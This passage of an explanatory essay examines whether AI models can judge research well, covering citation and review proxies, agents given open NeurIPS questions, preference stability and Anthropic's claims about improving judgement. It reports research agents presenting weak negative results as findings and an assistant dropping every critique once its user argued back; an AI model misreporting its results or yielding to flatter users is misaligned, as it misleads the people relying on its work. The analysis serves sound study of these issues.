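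Citations measure how much other researchers use or mention a paper. A popular dataset can collect thousands of citations without containing a new idea, and a careful negative result may collect very few even if it saves other researchers months of work. A model trained to write proposals that maximise predicted citations could learn to favour crowded topics. Citation data also leave out projects that nobody carried out, and a model may have memorised which older papers became famous. Testers can rule out memorisation by using papers published after the model's training data ends, but those papers have had little time to attract citations.

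Conference decisions come sooner, but they are very noisy. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, describe two experiments at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in which two committees reviewed the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of decisions, and about half of the papers that one accepted would have failed with the other. Together these figures imply how many papers each committee accepted. If that share is $a$, then $a/2$ of the papers passed only the first committee and $a/2$ only the second, so

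$$\frac{a}{2} + \frac{a}{2} = a \approx 0.25$$

A program that predicted rejection every time would therefore be right about 75% of the time, as often as a second committee of experts. High accuracy at predicting acceptance means little unless the test contains equal numbers of accepted and rejected papers. The reviewers also read finished papers, so their decisions depended on the experiments and writing as well as the idea.

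### Agents with an open research question

Kirgis and colleagues used better-informed reviewers. They took the central questions of two papers that were under review at NeurIPS but not yet public, and gave each question to an agent, a model that can run programs and search the web by itself. The original authors then graded the paper the agent wrote as if reviewing it for the conference. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables receives unfamiliar data. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and further credits for experiments.

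The agents did all the engineering. They surveyed the literature, repaired broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. Nine of the 11 collaborators who made predictions had expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't fix. But the authors gave the two papers scores of 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

The agents' first hypotheses resembled the authors' own early approaches. Their main problem was judging what their evidence showed. Both agents gave up their most ambitious ideas within ten hours, after trying them on small datasets they had written or selected themselves, and then presented weak negative results as findings. The agent studying personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both agents left more than half of their model budget unspent.

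A separate copy of the model, which saw only the finished paper, gave the agents feedback over 15 rounds of revision. It never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the objections that the authors later made. But it mixed them with minor complaints, and the agents treated all of them as about equally serious. They mostly added caveats and narrowed their claims, even though the criticism called for a different design.

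Kirgis and colleagues take this as a sign that models judge research better than they produce it, a gap like the one Motwani and colleagues used to train models on stories. If models can already recognise bad research, RL could in principle use their verdicts as a reward. But as Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge, both papers were poor, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have seemed just as accurate. To rule this out, someone would have to test the same reviewer on good papers.

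Two papers are a small sample, and the graders had their own preferred approaches and knew that an AI had written the papers. But the failures were clear, and a repeat of one question with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had nearly all the same ones. TASTE would not have revealed these weaknesses, because it tests the choice between proposals but not the decisions that follow.

### Whether a preference survives an argument

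An essay in the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge gives a different reason to doubt that models will become good judges. Its author argues that taste consists mainly of rejecting things, and that the test of taste is how well a judgement withstands opposition. Companies make their assistants agreeable because they sell them to people of every taste, so an assistant gives up its preferences as soon as a user objects. As evidence, the author describes sending the essay to Fable 5.2, which found five flaws and withdrew all of them after the author argued back.

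We can't tell from a single conversation whether the model yielded to pressure or to good points, and the author admits to using "arguments and vibes". Refusing to yield wouldn't prove that the model has taste either. The researchers in TASTE revised their scores after talking to a colleague, and those who were confident then agreed with outsiders at least as often as before.

A fairer test would follow the design that Li and colleagues used for common sense. A tester would object to every verdict a model gave, using a sound argument when the verdict was wrong and an empty one when it was right. If the model drops a share $p_W$ of its wrong verdicts and $p_R$ of its right ones, its score is

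$$F = p_W - p_R$$

A model would score 0 if it always gave in or never did. The method needs verdicts that everyone agrees are wrong, so it suits arguments with a clear flaw better than proposals or novels.

Baig and colleagues ran a simpler test of whether a model's preference stays the same when nobody objects. Reversing the order of the two proposals changed the stated probabilities by an average of 25 points in the least stable model, but by only four in Fable 5, about as much as repeating the question in the same order did. The less stable models also tended to score lower. Some of the models, though not all, evidently have no settled preference.

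The agents that Kirgis and colleagues studied fit the essay's prediction better. They retreated from their claims under criticism, and both gave too much weight to their most lenient outside reviewer. But they were not trying to please a customer. The essay's commercial argument applies to chat assistants, and a developer who trains a model only to judge research has no user for it to flatter. The author also accepts that nothing intrinsic prevents a model from having taste. A developer who starts from a chat model may still have to train out its agreeable habits.

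### Whether judgement keeps pace

In June 2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* presented judgement as improving along with other skills. According to the essay, every capability the company can measure, including "squishier" ones such as code quality, "has so far followed the same curve".

Its most relevant evidence comes from 129 moments when an Anthropic researcher, working with Claude, took a step that led the work off course. Various Claude models saw only the work up to that point and proposed a next step. Another copy of Claude, which knew how the session ended, then chose between the model's step and the researcher's. Opus 4.5, the company's best model in November 2025, won 51% of these comparisons. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview won 64%.

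Anthropic deliberately picked moments when people chose badly. At another 127 moments, when the researcher's step was already good, the models had the better idea only about 20% of the time. If researchers went wrong at one moment in five, a model with these results would have the better idea at $0.2 \times 64 + 0.8 \times 20 \approx 29\%$ of all moments. The rise from 51% to 64% suggests progress, but it doesn't show that models choose better than researchers in ordinary work.

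The essay also reports that Claude's success rate on the most open-ended coding tasks reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. In its example, a fault was crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. Nobody told Claude how to find the cause, but anyone could see afterwards whether the crashes had stopped. The essay mentions explaining jokes, theory of mind and linguistic riddles as precedents for research taste. People can write answer keys for many such tasks, as they did for HumorBench and the belief puzzles, but not for the choice of a research direction.

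Anthropic says people are still better than AI at choosing research problems, and that it is unclear whether current methods can change that. It argues that most progress in AI is incremental, so automating the rest of the work would speed up development a great deal even if Claude never acquired good taste in problems.

Toby Ord expects unverifiable tasks to gain less from current training and perhaps to level off lower. This is compatible with much of what Anthropic reports, since judgement could improve with every new model and still stop short of the best researchers. The lack of a bend in the curve so far is weak evidence against a ceiling. Suppose a skill grows along an S-shaped curve with ceiling $L$, growth rate $k$ and midpoint $t_0$. Long before the midpoint,

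$$y(t) = \frac{L}{1 + e^{-k(t - t_0)}} \approx \big(L e^{-k t_0}\big)\, e^{kt}$$

The early scores determine $k$ and the product in brackets, but not $L$ by itself. A skill that will soon level off at a low ceiling can therefore have the same early scores as one that will level off much later at a high ceiling.

The available scores are mixed. The five Claude models in TASTE released between October 2025 and April 2026 averaged 52%, and the four released between May and July 2026 averaged 54.5%. Scores barely rose over a period when, by Anthropic's account, open-ended coding improved enormously, which fits Ord's expectation. The steady rise in the Conceptual Reasoning Index fits Anthropic's expectation better. Neither series is long enough to show where judgement will level off, and TASTE is too small to rule out a moderate improvement.

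A better comparison would follow many generations of models on pairs of tasks from the same field, such as running a specified experiment and choosing which experiment to run. People who had supplied no training data would judge the choices, and each score would be expressed as a share of the gap between chance and expert performance. On that scale, Fable 5's result in TASTE is $(60 - 50)/(77 - 50)$, or 37%. The test would also need about 1,000 independent pairs of proposals to narrow the interval from ±10 points to ±3.

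Even a clear trend wouldn't show what caused it, because developers change several kinds of training at once. To isolate the effect of training on checkable tasks, a developer could train one model by RL on those tasks alone and test its judgement at intervals. If its judgement stopped improving while its scores on the checkable tasks kept rising, that would support Ord's view; if both kept improving, that would support Anthropic's. The most informative labels for the judgement test would come from carrying out a random sample of proposals, including some that experts had rejected, because there is no other way to tell whether the experts were right.
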